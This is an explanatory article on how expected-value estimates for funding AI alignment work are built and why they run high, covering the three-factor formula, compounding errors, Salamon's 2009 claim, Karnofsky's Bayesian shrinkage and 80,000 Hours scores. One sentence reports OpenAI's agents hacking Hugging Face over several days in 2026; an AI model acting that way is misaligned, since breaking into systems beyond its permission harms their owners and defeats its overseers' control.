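# Expected-value estimates in prioritising AI alignment work, and why they tend to be too high

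## How an estimate of impact is built

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) also includes avoiding harmful side effects in its description. Much of the worry is about systems that do not exist yet, because a method that controls today's models may fail on more capable ones. Some researchers and funders believe that such a failure could kill everyone or permanently destroy most of what humanity could otherwise achieve. They call the probability of such an outcome existential risk.

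AI companies, governments and philanthropic foundations fund AI alignment work. The companies employ alignment researchers, and some also fund outsiders. OpenAI gave £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, a fund launched in 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, OpenAI considers developers uniquely placed to do research that needs large-scale computing and advanced models, while outside teams can pursue ideas that don't fit any single company's plans. The fund reached £27 million with money from several governments, companies and foundations. Its grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, applications have closed and a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely.

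Philanthropic money is larger. The biggest foundation in the field is Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), which is funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, a wider category than alignment, at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion likely in 2026. One grant, to a new alignment research organisation called Resolution, was $160 million. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), which relies partly on guesses from public information, lists ten other funders. By its figures, Coefficient Giving gave more in 2025 than all ten combined.

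Funders turn down far more applications than they accept. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications to the Alignment Project's first round, of which assessors shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The funded projects included one at Stanford to make the training of AI models more predictable and one by economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere on the rules and incentives around deployed systems. The assessors considered relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the strength of the team. None of these criteria measures how much good a project would do, or provides a way to compare the value of a theorem about training with that of a theory of incentives. Both projects aim to make the future safer, but funders have to commit the money before anyone can see whether they will. Estimating expected impact is an attempt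 to measure such projects in a single unit despite these difficulties.

### Expected value and the terms around it

The expected value of an action is the sum of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a research project has a 5% chance of preventing 1,000 deaths, a 1% chance of backfiring and causing 500, and otherwise changes nothing. Its expected value is 0.05 × 1,000 − 0.01 × 500, or 45 deaths prevented. None of the possible results is 45 deaths prevented, and the most likely, at 94%, is no change. The figure is useful for ranking options, and it works best for a funder who makes many separate bets, because wins and losses then average out. Bets against a single global catastrophe average out much less well, because they all concern one event that either happens or doesn't.

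Cost-effectiveness is the expected good per unit of money or work. If the project costs $900,000, it prevents one death for every $20,000 in expectation.

Two further distinctions can greatly change such a price. Suppose a training programme has spent $10 million to train 100 researchers, an average of $100,000 each. If the strongest applicants already have places, another $1 million may train only four more, at $250,000 each. A donor deciding today needs to know this marginal impact, meaning what additional money adds, rather than the average. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise. If three of the four researchers would have entered the field without the programme, the counterfactual impact of the extra $1 million is one researcher, at ten times the average price.

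### The three-factor formula

For whole problems, as opposed to single projects, the most common method splits cost-effectiveness into importance, tractability and neglectedness. Holden Karnofsky developed it around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, the branch of the charity evaluator GiveWell that later became Open Philanthropy. That history comes from the EA Forum's *ITN framework*, an entry on the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the ways of doing most good with limited resources. In late 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt worked out a version with exact units, which 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, went on to present:

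- importance = good done / % of the problem solved
- tractability = % of the problem solved / % increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources / extra dollar

Multiplying importance, tractability and neglectedness gives the good done per extra dollar. "% of the problem solved" cancels because it is the denominator of importance and the numerator of tractability. "% increase in resources" cancels between tractability and neglectedness in the same way.

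In an invented example, solving a problem completely would save 1 million years of healthy life, so each percentage point solved would save 10,000 years. Doubling the resources would solve 10% of it, or 0.1 points for each 1% increase. The world spends $10 million a year on it, so one more dollar is an increase of 0.00001%. That dollar would save 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.00001 = 0.01 healthy years, or one healthy year per $100.

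This calculation credits every dollar in a doubling with the same effect, although the early dollars probably do more. 80,000 Hours argues in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* that people take the best opportunities first, so returns diminish, most likely logarithmically. Under logarithmic returns, each doubling solves the same share of the problem, and the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to the money already there. In the example, the first extra dollar would then buy 0.0144 years instead of 0.01. Where returns are constant or increasing, neglectedness no longer makes the next dollar more valuable. According to the EA Forum entry, Will MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder have proposed a framework for such cases that replaces neglectedness with a factor they call leverage.

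Funding for AI safety has grown fast enough for the third factor, neglectedness, to matter. Coefficient Giving's yearly commitments are on course to be about six times as large in 2026 as in 2024. If those were the only resources, and importance and tractability had not changed, a dollar in 2026 would do about a sixth of the good it did in 2024. Tractability may well have changed too, in either direction, but an estimate that still uses 2024 spending overstates neglectedness.

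It is hard to decide which resources to count, such as whether to include the salary of a company engineer who makes a chatbot follow instructions. 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort, by people consciously working on the problem. It accounts for indirect effort by lowering tractability, since others will already have tried many of the promising approaches. An analyst who leaves out indirect effort without lowering tractability will overstate the value of new money. The estimate also depends on how the problem is defined. Narrow, well-chosen problems score better than broad ones, and importance and neglectedness have to describe the same problem for their ratio to be meaningful.

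Tractability is typically the hardest of the three to score, because the analyst has to predict what future work will achieve. Past programmes offer some guidance in global health, but in alignment it is not even obvious what a tenth of a solution would look like. 80,000 Hours handles this with expected value, giving a 10% chance of solving the whole problem the same score as a guaranteed 10% reduction. The "share solved" is then best read as a share of the risk removed. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that problems can easily differ 300-fold in scale, but that it takes special circumstances to justify the very strong claim that one is 100 times as tractable as another.

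Coefficient Giving still chooses its causes by these criteria. It calls them proxies for cost-effectiveness and describes them in words, without Cotton-Barratt's units (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

### From a level of risk to lives

Estimates for alignment often take another form, a chain that begins with the chance of a catastrophe and ends with lives saved per dollar. The inputs below are invented, for a research programme costing $100 million:

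- a 25% chance that AI powerful enough to cause a global catastrophe arrives in the period considered
- a 10% chance that it then causes one, if nobody funds further work
- 20% of that danger is of a kind that alignment research could remove
- the programme supplies 1% of the research needed to remove it
- 8 billion lives are at stake

The first two figures give a risk of 2.5%. The next two imply that the programme removes 0.2% of this risk, lowering it by 0.005 percentage points. Multiplying that reduction by 8 billion people gives an expected 400,000 lives saved, at $250 per life.

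The chain and the three-factor formula can describe the same judgement. The number of lives and the level of risk together correspond to importance, while the share of the risk that the programme removes for its cost combines tractability with neglectedness. The chain lets a reader dispute each link separately, but it also makes it easy to use an average where a marginal figure belongs. For example, if the programme supplies 1% of the research but other funders would have paid for half of that work anyway, the counterfactual share is 0.5% and the cost of saving a life doubles to $500.

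### How errors multiply

None of those five inputs is a measurement. Suppose that for each there is a 90% chance that the true value is within a factor of three of the stated figure. The 10% then becomes a range from about 3% to 30%, which is modest because people who study AI risk disagree by more than that. Even the count of lives could change by a factor of three, falling if a catastrophe would spare most people and rising if the analyst includes some of those not yet born.

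When the errors are independent, some inputs will be too high and others too low, so the errors partly offset each other. Multiplying inputs adds their logarithms, and the spread of a sum of equal, independent errors grows with the square root of their number. If the logarithms of the errors follow a bell curve, five inputs that are each uncertain by a factor of 3 either way give a product that is uncertain by a factor of 3^√5, or about 11.7, either way. If every error points in the same direction, the product can be off by a factor of 3^5, or 243.

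| Factors, each uncertain threefold | Combined range, independent errors | Combined range, errors in the same direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4.7 | 9 |
| 3 | 6.7 | 27 |
| 5 | 11.7 | 243 |

If the errors are independent, a programme estimated to save a life for $250 might do so for anything from $21 to $2,900. If the errors all run in the same direction, the range widens to about $1 to $61,000, and at the top of that range many health charities would save a life for less.

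The truth usually lies between the two columns, because inputs share assumptions. Someone convinced that powerful AI is near may also think it more dangerous and the available research more urgent. The value of the research also depends on when AI arrives. According to the abstract of a modelling project published by the Future of Life Institute, direct safety work is preferable if human-level AI comes soon, while theoretical work and capability building matter more if it is distant. A mistake about the date can therefore affect several inputs. 80,000 Hours, which scores its factors on a logarithmic scale and adds them, warns that the sum is more uncertain than any of the scores.

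Wide ranges also raise the expected value. An error of a factor of twelve upwards adds eleven times the central figure, while an error downwards can subtract at most the figure itself. With five independent errors of this size, the average number of lives saved per dollar is about three times the product of the central guesses. An analyst who admits to knowing less, and so widens the ranges around the same guesses, gets a higher expected value. The calculation is correct, but most of the increase comes from combinations of inputs near their upper limits, which have the least evidence behind them.

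A single estimate of impact may be too high or too low, but choosing the most promising of many proposals favours those whose impact has been overestimated. If 100 proposals would each really save a life for $250, and an assessor's estimates were unbiased but off by the factor of about twelve just described, the best-looking proposal would typically appear to save a life for about $6. The top-ranked proposal is therefore almost certain to disappoint, even though the assessor has no bias towards optimism. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. The usual remedy is shrinkage, which means moving each estimate towards what one believed before seeing it, and moving less reliable estimates further.

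### Why nobody can simply check

Errors of this size would matter less if funders could compare their estimates with results. A charity that works on lead poisoning can measure lead in children's blood before and after its work. The programme in the example is much harder to evaluate because it only lowers the chance of catastrophe from 2.5% to 2.495%. If no catastrophe happens, that is little evidence that the programme worked, since that outcome was 97.5% likely without it. A catastrophe would not show that the programme was a bad bet, and there may be nobody left to evaluate it. Funders can observe only one history, but by the usual statistical standards, detecting a difference that small would take about 150 million histories with the programme and as many without it.

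Long delays also make impact harder to estimate. A grant made this year may affect systems that companies build much later, after other research has changed the problem, and the funder never observes what would have happened without the money. 80,000 Hours considers ordinary cost-effectiveness analysis extremely hard in fields such as original research, because no one knows how long a discovery will take.

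Funders can observe earlier links in the chain, such as papers, trained researchers and methods that companies adopt. They can also observe failures well short of catastrophe. In 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over several days, and outside researchers investigated. This evidence can correct the early inputs, but getting from them to a change in existential risk still takes a judgement that no observation has tested. For goals such as a lower probability of a global catastrophe, Coefficient Giving finds formal cost-effectiveness analysis of individual grants less illuminating, and relies more on intermediate goals, qualitative comparison and ranking grants against each other. It also notes that a company that misjudges its product eventually runs out of money, while philanthropy in general has no similar mechanism for moving capital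 to better uses.

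## The 2009 estimate of eight lives saved per dollar

Anna Salamon, a staff member of the Singularity Institute, gave the last talk at its yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, in 2009. The institute was a non-profit that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. Salamon argued for writing down rough numbers before making large decisions, and her main example was AI. The New Atlantis (2009) reported that she put the risk at 7% and the number of lives affected at about 7 billion, and that she ended by recommending that people fund AI research and the institute. In a transcript that a reader quoted under a fundraising appeal from the Singularity Institute (2011), she estimated that something like 800 lives would be saved for each half day of work or each $100, which is eight lives per dollar. Her slide showed the same estimate.

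The New Atlantis took the 7% to be the chance of the world ending. It was probably something else. A member of the online audience who later redid the calculation, using what he described as Salamon's figures, listed four inputs:

- an 80% chance that AI of this kind arrives before humanity dies out for some other reason
- an 80% chance that it would kill everyone
- a 40% chance that people manage to build safeguards
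- a 30% chance that current work is what saves them

These multiply to 7.7%, which he gave as 7%. On this reading, Salamon put the probability of the danger at 64%, and the 7% was the chance that work already under way would avert it.

Seven per cent of 7 billion is 490 million expected lives. To save eight lives per dollar, the work must cost about $61 million, and to save 800 lives per half day, it must take about 1,200 working years. The two figures are consistent if each working year costs roughly $50,000. So the calculation, as far as it can be reconstructed, assumes that about 1,200 working years of research have a 7% chance of saving the world, and divides the expected lives saved equally across that work.

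The estimate depends mostly on the 30% figure, and nobody had a record of similar work to base it on. Sharing the credit equally also produces an average, when a donor needs the marginal figure. A commenter found the same flaw in a later estimate, *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety*.

Salamon did warn her audience not to "trust this calculation too much", because it contained many simplifications and guessed figures. She advised anyone who thought the stakes might be high to redo it more carefully. But she added that she had discussed it with a lot of people and that "the bargain seems robust". She thought that if AI developed more slowly than she assumed, the result might be ten times lower but would still be an unprecedented amount of good for a little money or time.

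In September 2013 a critic revived the figure and presented it as a claim about donations to the institute, by then called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In the argument that followed, a colleague of Salamon's at the institute said he definitely disagreed with the remark about robustness, and Salamon agreed with him. She said the issue seemed more complicated to her than it had in 2009, and that she would no longer call any particular calculation robust. Her estimate of what a donation achieves was lower "(though still high)", but she did not give a new number.

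Salamon claimed in writing that donations to the institute itself would save about eight lives per dollar. One defender argued that the critic had misquoted her, because her talk estimated the value of AI turning out well and the institute studied only one way of bringing that about, so the estimate did not give the value of a dollar donated to the institute. That fairly describes her slide, but she had made the narrower claim in a reply to a donor. He had $1,000 to give and had asked why he should choose the institute over the SENS Foundation, which funds research on ageing. The reply, which gave Salamon's address at the institute and for which the donor thanked her by name, estimated "8 expected current lives saved per dollar donated", plus a far larger number of future lives. She called the figure a very crude ballpark. By that figure, the donor's $1,000 would save 8,000 people. She said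 the money would buy nearly a month of a junior researcher's time, to help with projects such as academic papers, but she didn't explain how the papers would lead to saving 8,000 people.

Donors still cared about the estimate two years after the talk. Peter Wildeford commented on the institute's 2011 appeal that he would give it his money if the claim of eight lives per dollar was true. Other donors were matching gifts to the appeal up to $125,000, so a fully matched appeal would have raised $250,000, enough to save 2 million people at that rate. Another reader replied that a back-of-the-envelope calculation with a result like that is probably wrong.

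### Karnofsky's correction

It is hard to act on the suspicion that an estimate is too good to be true without knowing how much to discount it. In August 2011 Holden Karnofsky, then at GiveWell, proposed a way to work this out. He was criticising people who choose charities by multiplying rough guesses and taking the product at face value. His examples came mostly from global poverty, and he did not single out Salamon's estimate. He accepted expected value as a goal and described himself as risk-neutral in his giving, but he objected to ranking well-tested estimates and wild guesses by the same standard.

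Rating websites deal with a small version of the problem. A restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars is probably not better than one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Karnofsky pointed to BeerAdvocate, a site that in effect gave every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score of 3.66. A beer with a single five-star review then scores 3.78, and one with a hundred five-star reviews scores 4.88. A beer's score stays close to the site's average until it has enough real reviews to outweigh the imaginary ones.

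Charities don't have a number of reviews, so Karnofsky used two spreads instead. The first is the spread of the prior, which is what a donor believes about the value of such actions before seeing the estimate. The second is the spread of the estimate error, the difference between the estimate and the truth. He assumed that the prior and the error both follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and asked Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, to write up the mathematics.

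Let v be the true value of a donation, m and s the mean and standard deviation of the prior, x the estimate and e the standard deviation of its error. By Bayes's rule, the probability of each v after seeing x is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of getting the estimate x if v is true:

exp(−(v − m)²/2s²) × exp(−(x − v)²/2e²)

Multiplying two bell curves gives another bell curve, whose mean lies at its peak. At the peak the slope of the combined exponent is zero, so (v − m)/s² = (x − v)/e². Solving for v gives

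corrected value = (m/s² + x/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²)

The corrected value is an average of the prior mean and the estimate, each weighted by one over its variance (the square of its standard deviation). Take a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, where 0 stands for an average charity, and an estimate of 10. If the estimate's error has a standard deviation of 0.5, the corrected value is 8. If the error's standard deviation is 1, the corrected value is 5. If it is 10, the corrected value is about 0.1, so the estimate has almost no influence.

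### Why a larger claim earns less belief

Karnofsky then considered estimates so rough that the right answer could easily be zero or twice the stated figure. He gave an estimate of X an error with a standard deviation of X. With a prior mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1, the formula becomes

(X/X²) / (1 + 1/X²) = X/(X² + 1)

The corrected value is highest, at 0.5, for a claim of 1. It falls to about 0.1 for a claim of 10 and about 0.001 for a claim of 1,000, because the estimate is weighted by 1/(X² + 1). Making a large claim ten times larger cuts its weight to about a hundredth, so the corrected value falls to about a tenth.

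Karnofsky offered this as an answer to a puzzle that philosophers call Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands $10 and threatens to harm an astronomical number of people if he doesn't get it. The victim thinks the stranger is almost certainly lying, but if the victim holds the chance of honesty fixed, however small, the stranger can name enough people to make paying look worthwhile. Someone who gives a claim a 99.99% chance of being worthless and a 0.01% chance of being exactly right may feel very cautious. But if the claim is a million standard deviations above average, that discount still leaves it worth 100 standard deviations, while Karnofsky's formula leaves it worth one millionth of a standard deviation. The difference arises because the cautious person picked 99.99% without looking at the size of the claim, while the prior makes a claim less credible the further it lies from everything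 the donor has seen.

The correction would drastically reduce Salamon's estimate. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety*, a 2026 post by a university student, uses $4,000 as the cost of saving a life through GiveWell's top charities. If, for illustration, one life per $4,000 is one standard deviation above an average charity, then eight lives per dollar is 32,000 standard deviations above it. The corrected value is about 1/32,000 of a standard deviation, which makes the institute almost exactly average. After the correction, Salamon's pessimistic case, which assumes slower AI and a tenth of the benefit, would come out ten times better than her main one.

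An estimate's corrected value can rise if other evidence supports it. In November 2011 Karnofsky calculated by how much in GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*. If K independent estimates all come to X, each with error X, the variance of their average is X²/K and the corrected value is KX/(X² + K). This peaks at X = √K, where it equals √K/2. Four estimates allow a corrected value of up to 1, and a hundred allow up to 5. Karnofsky doubted that redoing a calculation would bring this benefit, since different calculations tend to share the same data and simplifications. He recommended checking a charity's story from many angles, and choosing a charity with a reasonably high estimate and the best evidence.

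### The dispute over error and priors

The surprising part of the result, that belief falls as the claim rises, needs the error to grow about as fast as the claim. Toby Ord, a philosopher who commented on the November post, doubted that it grows so quickly, and suggested half of X or the square root of X. The table gives the corrected value for a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

| Claim | Error fixed at 1 | Error √X | Error X/2 | Error X |
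|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.91 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

If the error is fixed, a larger claimed value X always gives a larger corrected value. If the error is √X, the corrected value levels off just below 1 and never falls. If the error is proportional to X, halving it moves the peak in the corrected value but doesn't remove it.

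Karnofsky replied that the error should stay proportional to X, because a back-of-the-envelope estimate is about equally likely to be worthless whatever number it produces. This is a reasonable assumption for guesses. If the error were √X, a claim of 100 would lie ten standard deviations above zero, so a donor would have to be practically certain that the true value was above zero merely because a rough guess was large. With an error of X, the estimate is very weak evidence. Whatever the size of X, the estimate is only 1.65 times as likely to appear if the claim is exactly right as if the true value is zero. A donor who began with odds of a million to one in favour of zero over the claim would still be at about 600,000 to one.

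Carl Shulman, another commenter, objected to the prior. A normal distribution has thin tails, so extreme values are almost impossible. It puts the chance of a charity being more than seven standard deviations above the mean at one in hundreds of billions. But vaccination in poor countries seems to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical spending in rich ones, and smallpox eradication and the Green Revolution in farming did far more good than ordinary projects. Someone who really held a normal prior could not believe such results even in hindsight, because fraud or a mistake in the data would always look more likely.

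Shulman also derived an absurd conclusion from the prior, which he called the "Charity Doomsday Argument". A few million dollars a year over a couple of decades paid for tracking 90% of the asteroids as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs. If humanity has a long and populous future, this work protected an enormous number of people for little money. The prior rules out charities that effective, so it implies that humanity has no such future. Beliefs about charities can't be good enough evidence for that prediction.

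Karnofsky agreed that nobody should hold a normal prior over lives saved. He said he had used one for simplicity, and that a log-normal prior, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve, was quite defensible and fitted the same framework. A log-normal prior allows for charities hundreds of times better than average, but Shulman thought it still made very large effects too improbable. Ord agreed, and added that it leaves no room for charities that do harm.

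The log-normal answer also weakens Karnofsky's argument more than he acknowledged. If a rough estimate is typically wrong by some constant factor, its error on a logarithmic scale stays the same size as the claim grows. The corrected value then keeps rising with the claim, though less than in proportion. Under a power law, the heavier-tailed kind of prior that Ord had partly in mind, a very large claim loses a constant fraction of its value. Under the log-normal prior, the corrected value falls as claims grow only if bigger claims are wrong by more orders of magnitude. They may well be, if they rest on more guesses or if the whole method could be mistaken, but that takes a separate argument. Large estimates should still be shrunk under any of these assumptions.

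How far a donor should shrink the estimate depends on which past cases they take as a guide. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher in the same discussion, agreed that a correction was needed and thought Karnofsky's prior fairly reasonable for health charities in poor countries, but not for efforts to prevent extinction. He argued that if there is any way to lower the risk of extinction, the benefit is astronomical, and that it would not be very surprising if someone's actions had a very small effect on that risk. Karnofsky answered that all opportunities to give money form a relevant reference class, and that he had looked at enough of them to be sceptical of any sufficiently large claim. Neither could settle this with data, because no one has a record of past attempts to prevent extinction and their results.

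Karnofsky trusted the formula less than the intuition behind it. He thought a formal correction was usually not feasible in charity, because a donor's sense of what is plausible draws on more experience than anyone can write down. He also said he had never seen such a correction in any of the many published cost-effectiveness estimates he had examined.

### The same calculation in 2026

People kept making estimates like Salamon's, generally without a correction. *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* was posted on LessWrong, a discussion site where many people concerned about AI risk write. It starts from a 10% risk from AI and assumes that 100 good papers, at $100,000 each, would persuade the 30% of researchers who don't yet take safety seriously but could be convinced. Each dollar then lowers the risk by 3 in a billion, which the post converts into a little over two lives.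 The author found even this suspiciously large. But 3 in a billion times 7 billion people is 21 lives, so the post's figure is about ten times too low, an error that is easy to miss when every plausible answer is astonishingly large.

In April 2026 another LessWrong post, *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, gave a deliberately low estimate and a best guess for the value of an hour of a researcher's time. The author spent a couple of hours on the work and also attempted an overestimate, which assumed that everyone lives until the heat death of the universe, but the calculator could not handle it.

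| | Low estimate | Best guess |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life at stake | 83 billion | about 500 billion |
| Effect of the whole field | 1% chance of a 1% cut in risk | 50% chance of a 5% cut in risk |
| Number of researchers | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| Years of research | 20 | 5 |
| Years of life saved per year of work | about 40 | about 1 million |

If 40 years of life count as one life, a researcher saves one person per year of work on the low estimate and one every five minutes of work on the best guess. To match the best guess by donating to a charity that saves a life for £2,500, the researcher would have to give £62.5 million a year.

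The two results differ by a factor of about 25,000, of which a factor of 250 comes from the guesses about what the field will achieve. As in 2009, the author divides the field's total by the number of people in it, which gives an average. The author also never states how likely extinction is. Multiplying the years at stake by the 5% is correct only if the 5% means five percentage points, or if extinction is otherwise certain. If the field instead removes a twentieth of a 10% risk, the best guess is ten times too high.

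A reader asked whether most safety researchers work on making products safe, which may do nothing to prevent extinction. The author conceded that the numbers had huge error bars and invited anyone who thought only 200 people were doing worthwhile work to adjust the estimate. But changing only the headcount divides the same total benefit among fewer people, so each of the 200 would be credited with saving a life about every 23 seconds. The reader's doubt should lower the field's assumed effect, which the author had guessed separately.

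The student's 2026 post is more careful. It assumes that each doubling of research removes a fixed share of the risk, and it counts only 30% of a new researcher's work as counterfactual. Even with inputs the student considered very conservative, it estimates that a graduate entering the field does as much good as someone who gives about $5 million a year to GiveWell's charities. The estimate is this high partly because the post counts 90 billion people as being at stake, most of them not yet born.

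It also used a 0.75% chance of catastrophe, attributed to the forecasting group Samotsvety. In May 2026 a member of the group pointed out that its actual estimate, from 2022, was 25%. The student, who had drafted the post and looked for sources with an AI model's help, could not say where the 0.75% came from and warned that other numbers were probably wrong too. With 25%, the answer would be about 33 times as high, or roughly $170 million a year. The member thought the other inputs were about right and the conclusion basically held, even more strongly.

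## How 80,000 Hours scored work on AI risk

For several years 80,000 Hours published scores to support its career advice on AI. AI has been at the top of its ranking since 2016, according to *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems*. Unlike Salamon's average, the scores estimate what one more person or dollar would add. They use the three-factor formula, with factors that 80,000 Hours calls scale, solvability and neglectedness.

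Each factor gets a score on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean ten times as much. A problem scores 16 for scale if solving it would lower the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points, and 14 if it would lower it by 1 percentage point. It scores 8 for neglectedness if the world spends $10 million a year on it, 6 at $100 million and 4 at $1 billion. It scores 4 for solvability if doubling the effort would solve 1% of it, and 6 if doubling would solve 10%. The analyst adds up the scores, because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the original numbers. A problem four points ahead of another is a hundred times better to work on.

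80,000 Hours also converts total scores back into results. A total of 28 points means that one more person lowers existential risk by 0.001 percentage points. For example, a problem reaches 28 with 16 points for scale (a 10% risk), 4 for solvability (doubling the staff removes 1% of that risk) and 8 for neglectedness (about 100 full-time staff). Adding another 100 people would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points, or 0.001 percentage points per person.

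To compare work on AI with work on health, 80,000 Hours needed an exchange rate between extinction risk and years of healthy life. It gave a 1-percentage-point cut in extinction risk the same score as saving a billion healthy years every year, which it likened to ending extreme poverty. It called such trade-offs extremely uncertain because they depend on how much future people matter. If the exchange rate is wrong by a factor of ten, the scores of problems measured by extinction risk shift by two points relative to those measured by health.

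### The scores and what replaced them

In an early profile of AI risk, reprinted by American Security Today, Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours gave AI 15 points for scale, 8 for neglectedness and 4 for solvability, a total of 27. According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, the 2016 scores implied that AI was over a thousand times more promising than health in developing countries, the lowest-rated of ten areas.

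80,000 Hours later raised its figures for both the risk and the spending. On the EA Forum, a reader called OmariZi asked why AI ranked above factory farming when their short ratings looked so similar. 80,000 Hours replied with the numbers behind the ratings. It put the chance of a severe, even existential catastrophe from AI within 100 years at about 10%, and spending at about $100 million a year. It estimated that doubling the effort would reduce the most serious risks by around 1%. These estimates scored 16, 6 and 4 points, for a total of 26. 80,000 Hours considered AI and factory farming about equally neglected and solvable, but thought AI was 100 to 1,000 times larger in scale.

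| Profile | Risk within 100 years | Resources | Effect of doubling them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiblin's | 1–10%, serious catastrophe | $10 million a year | about 1% |
| Quoted on the EA Forum | about 10%, severe or existential catastrophe | $100 million a year | about 1% |
| 2022 | about 10%, existential catastrophe | $50 million in 2020, 300 people | "moderately tractable" |
| Current | a range of other people's estimates | a few thousand people | no figure |

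Benjamin Hilton wrote the 2022 version, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*. He kept the 10% but applied it to existential catastrophe alone, and noted that some experts put the risk as low as 0.5% and others far above 50%. That range is a factor of 100, or four points. The current profile, *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, has no scores. It cites a group of reviewers whose estimates of the risk by 2070 ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, a spread of about 13 points.

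80,000 Hours still orders its list by the three factors, but it is "pretty sure" the order is wrong in some ways. Since April 2025 it has concentrated on the transition to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people can, and it no longer actively investigates problems unrelated to advanced AI. It has also divided AI risk into several problems. One is the danger that a small group uses AI to seize power. 80,000 Hours describes work on this problem as a new field with only a handful of people. A field that small would get a very high neglectedness score, which is fair only if the analyst also counts only the harm from such power grabs when scoring scale.

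### How much the world spends now

Two of the inputs, the risk and the effect of doubling, are opinions, but someone could in principle count the spending. Coefficient Giving's $351 million in 2025 was more than ten other funders gave combined, so the eleven together probably committed between $351 million and about $700 million. The total for 2026 is likely to pass $1 billion. These figures exclude what AI companies spend on their own safety staff.

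One organisation can now raise more than Wiblin's figure for the whole field. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that FAR.AI, a safety research group, received over $30 million in commitments in 2025. Coefficient Giving was one of the principal supporters, so adding FAR.AI's income to the funders' commitments would count some of the money twice.

Counts of the people working on AI risk are no more reliable. Hilton's estimate of 300 had a 90% confidence range of 100 to 1,500. 80,000 Hours thinks a 2025 count of 1,100 may be too low because it covers only organisations that call their work AI safety. That count apparently comes from *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, which uses a guess for the share of staff working on safety at non-technical organisations. A reader also objected that its list of those organisations included Google DeepMind but not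 OpenAI or Anthropic. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* gives about 1,000 people for alignment and control, while its problem list gives fewer than 10,000 for AI risks in general. The difference between 1,000 and 10,000 people changes the score by two points.

When the counts of money and people give different scores, the rule is to use the lower one. With spending at $1 billion a year, AI would get 4 points for neglectedness and, if the other scores stayed the same, 24 in total. One more person would then do about a thirtieth as much good as under Wiblin's scores.

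### What another $1 million would buy

The older profile's figures can be turned into a price per life. As an illustration, suppose that each doubling of yearly spending removes 1% of a 10% risk, and that 8 billion lives are at stake. A doubling then lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points and saves 8 million lives in expectation. If returns are logarithmic, adding d dollars to existing spending of S saves

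8,000,000 × log₂(1 + d/S) lives

The logarithm is the number of doublings that the extra money pays for. Adding $1 million to $100 million is 0.0144 of a doubling, which saves about 115,000 lives at about $9 each. Adding the same $1 million to $1 billion is 0.00144 of a doubling, which saves about 11,500 lives at about $87 each.

| Existing yearly spending | Lives saved by $1 million more | Cost per life |
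|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1,100,000 | $0.91 |
| $100 million | 115,000 | $9 |
| $351 million | 33,000 | $30 |
| $1 billion | 11,500 | $87 |

These are raw estimates, without any shrinkage of the kind Karnofsky proposed. They also assume that the catastrophe kills everyone, although 80,000 Hours still considers a catastrophe existential if people survive but permanently lose control to AI.

The rate of 1% sounds much less impressive than the price of $9, but 1% of a 10% risk to everyone is 8 million lives in expectation. Rachel Sadoff's student essay, *Artificial Intelligence as an Effective Altruism Cause Area*, called 1% negligible and asked whether work on AI could be effective at all. Sadoff's better objection was that 80,000 Hours had neither sourced nor explained its figure for the risk. The number of lives saved is proportional to the risk, so at 0.5%, the low end of the range Hilton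 reported, the $87 becomes about $1,700.

The profile also doesn't specify how long spending has to stay doubled. In the illustration, one year is enough to remove 1% of the risk. If it takes twenty years of doubled spending to get that result, every price in the table rises twentyfold.

### Why low spending raises the score

The $9 and $87 figures differ only in how much other people are assumed to spend, with the difficulty of the research and the size of the danger held the same. If others spent $1 million a year, the next dollar would save lives at about nine cents each. If they spent nothing, the formula would break down, because any amount is an infinite percentage increase on zero. 80,000 Hours avoids this by assuming that every problem already gets at least $1 million a year, unless a thorough search shows otherwise.

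Assuming logarithmic returns can be justified for problems that nobody understands well. Suppose the total cost of solving a problem is unknown, but is as likely to lie between $100 million and $200 million as between $1 billion and $2 billion. Each doubling of spending then has the same chance of solving the problem. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* cites mathematics as supporting evidence, since researchers prove a roughly constant percentage of open conjectures each year while the number of mathematicians grows exponentially.

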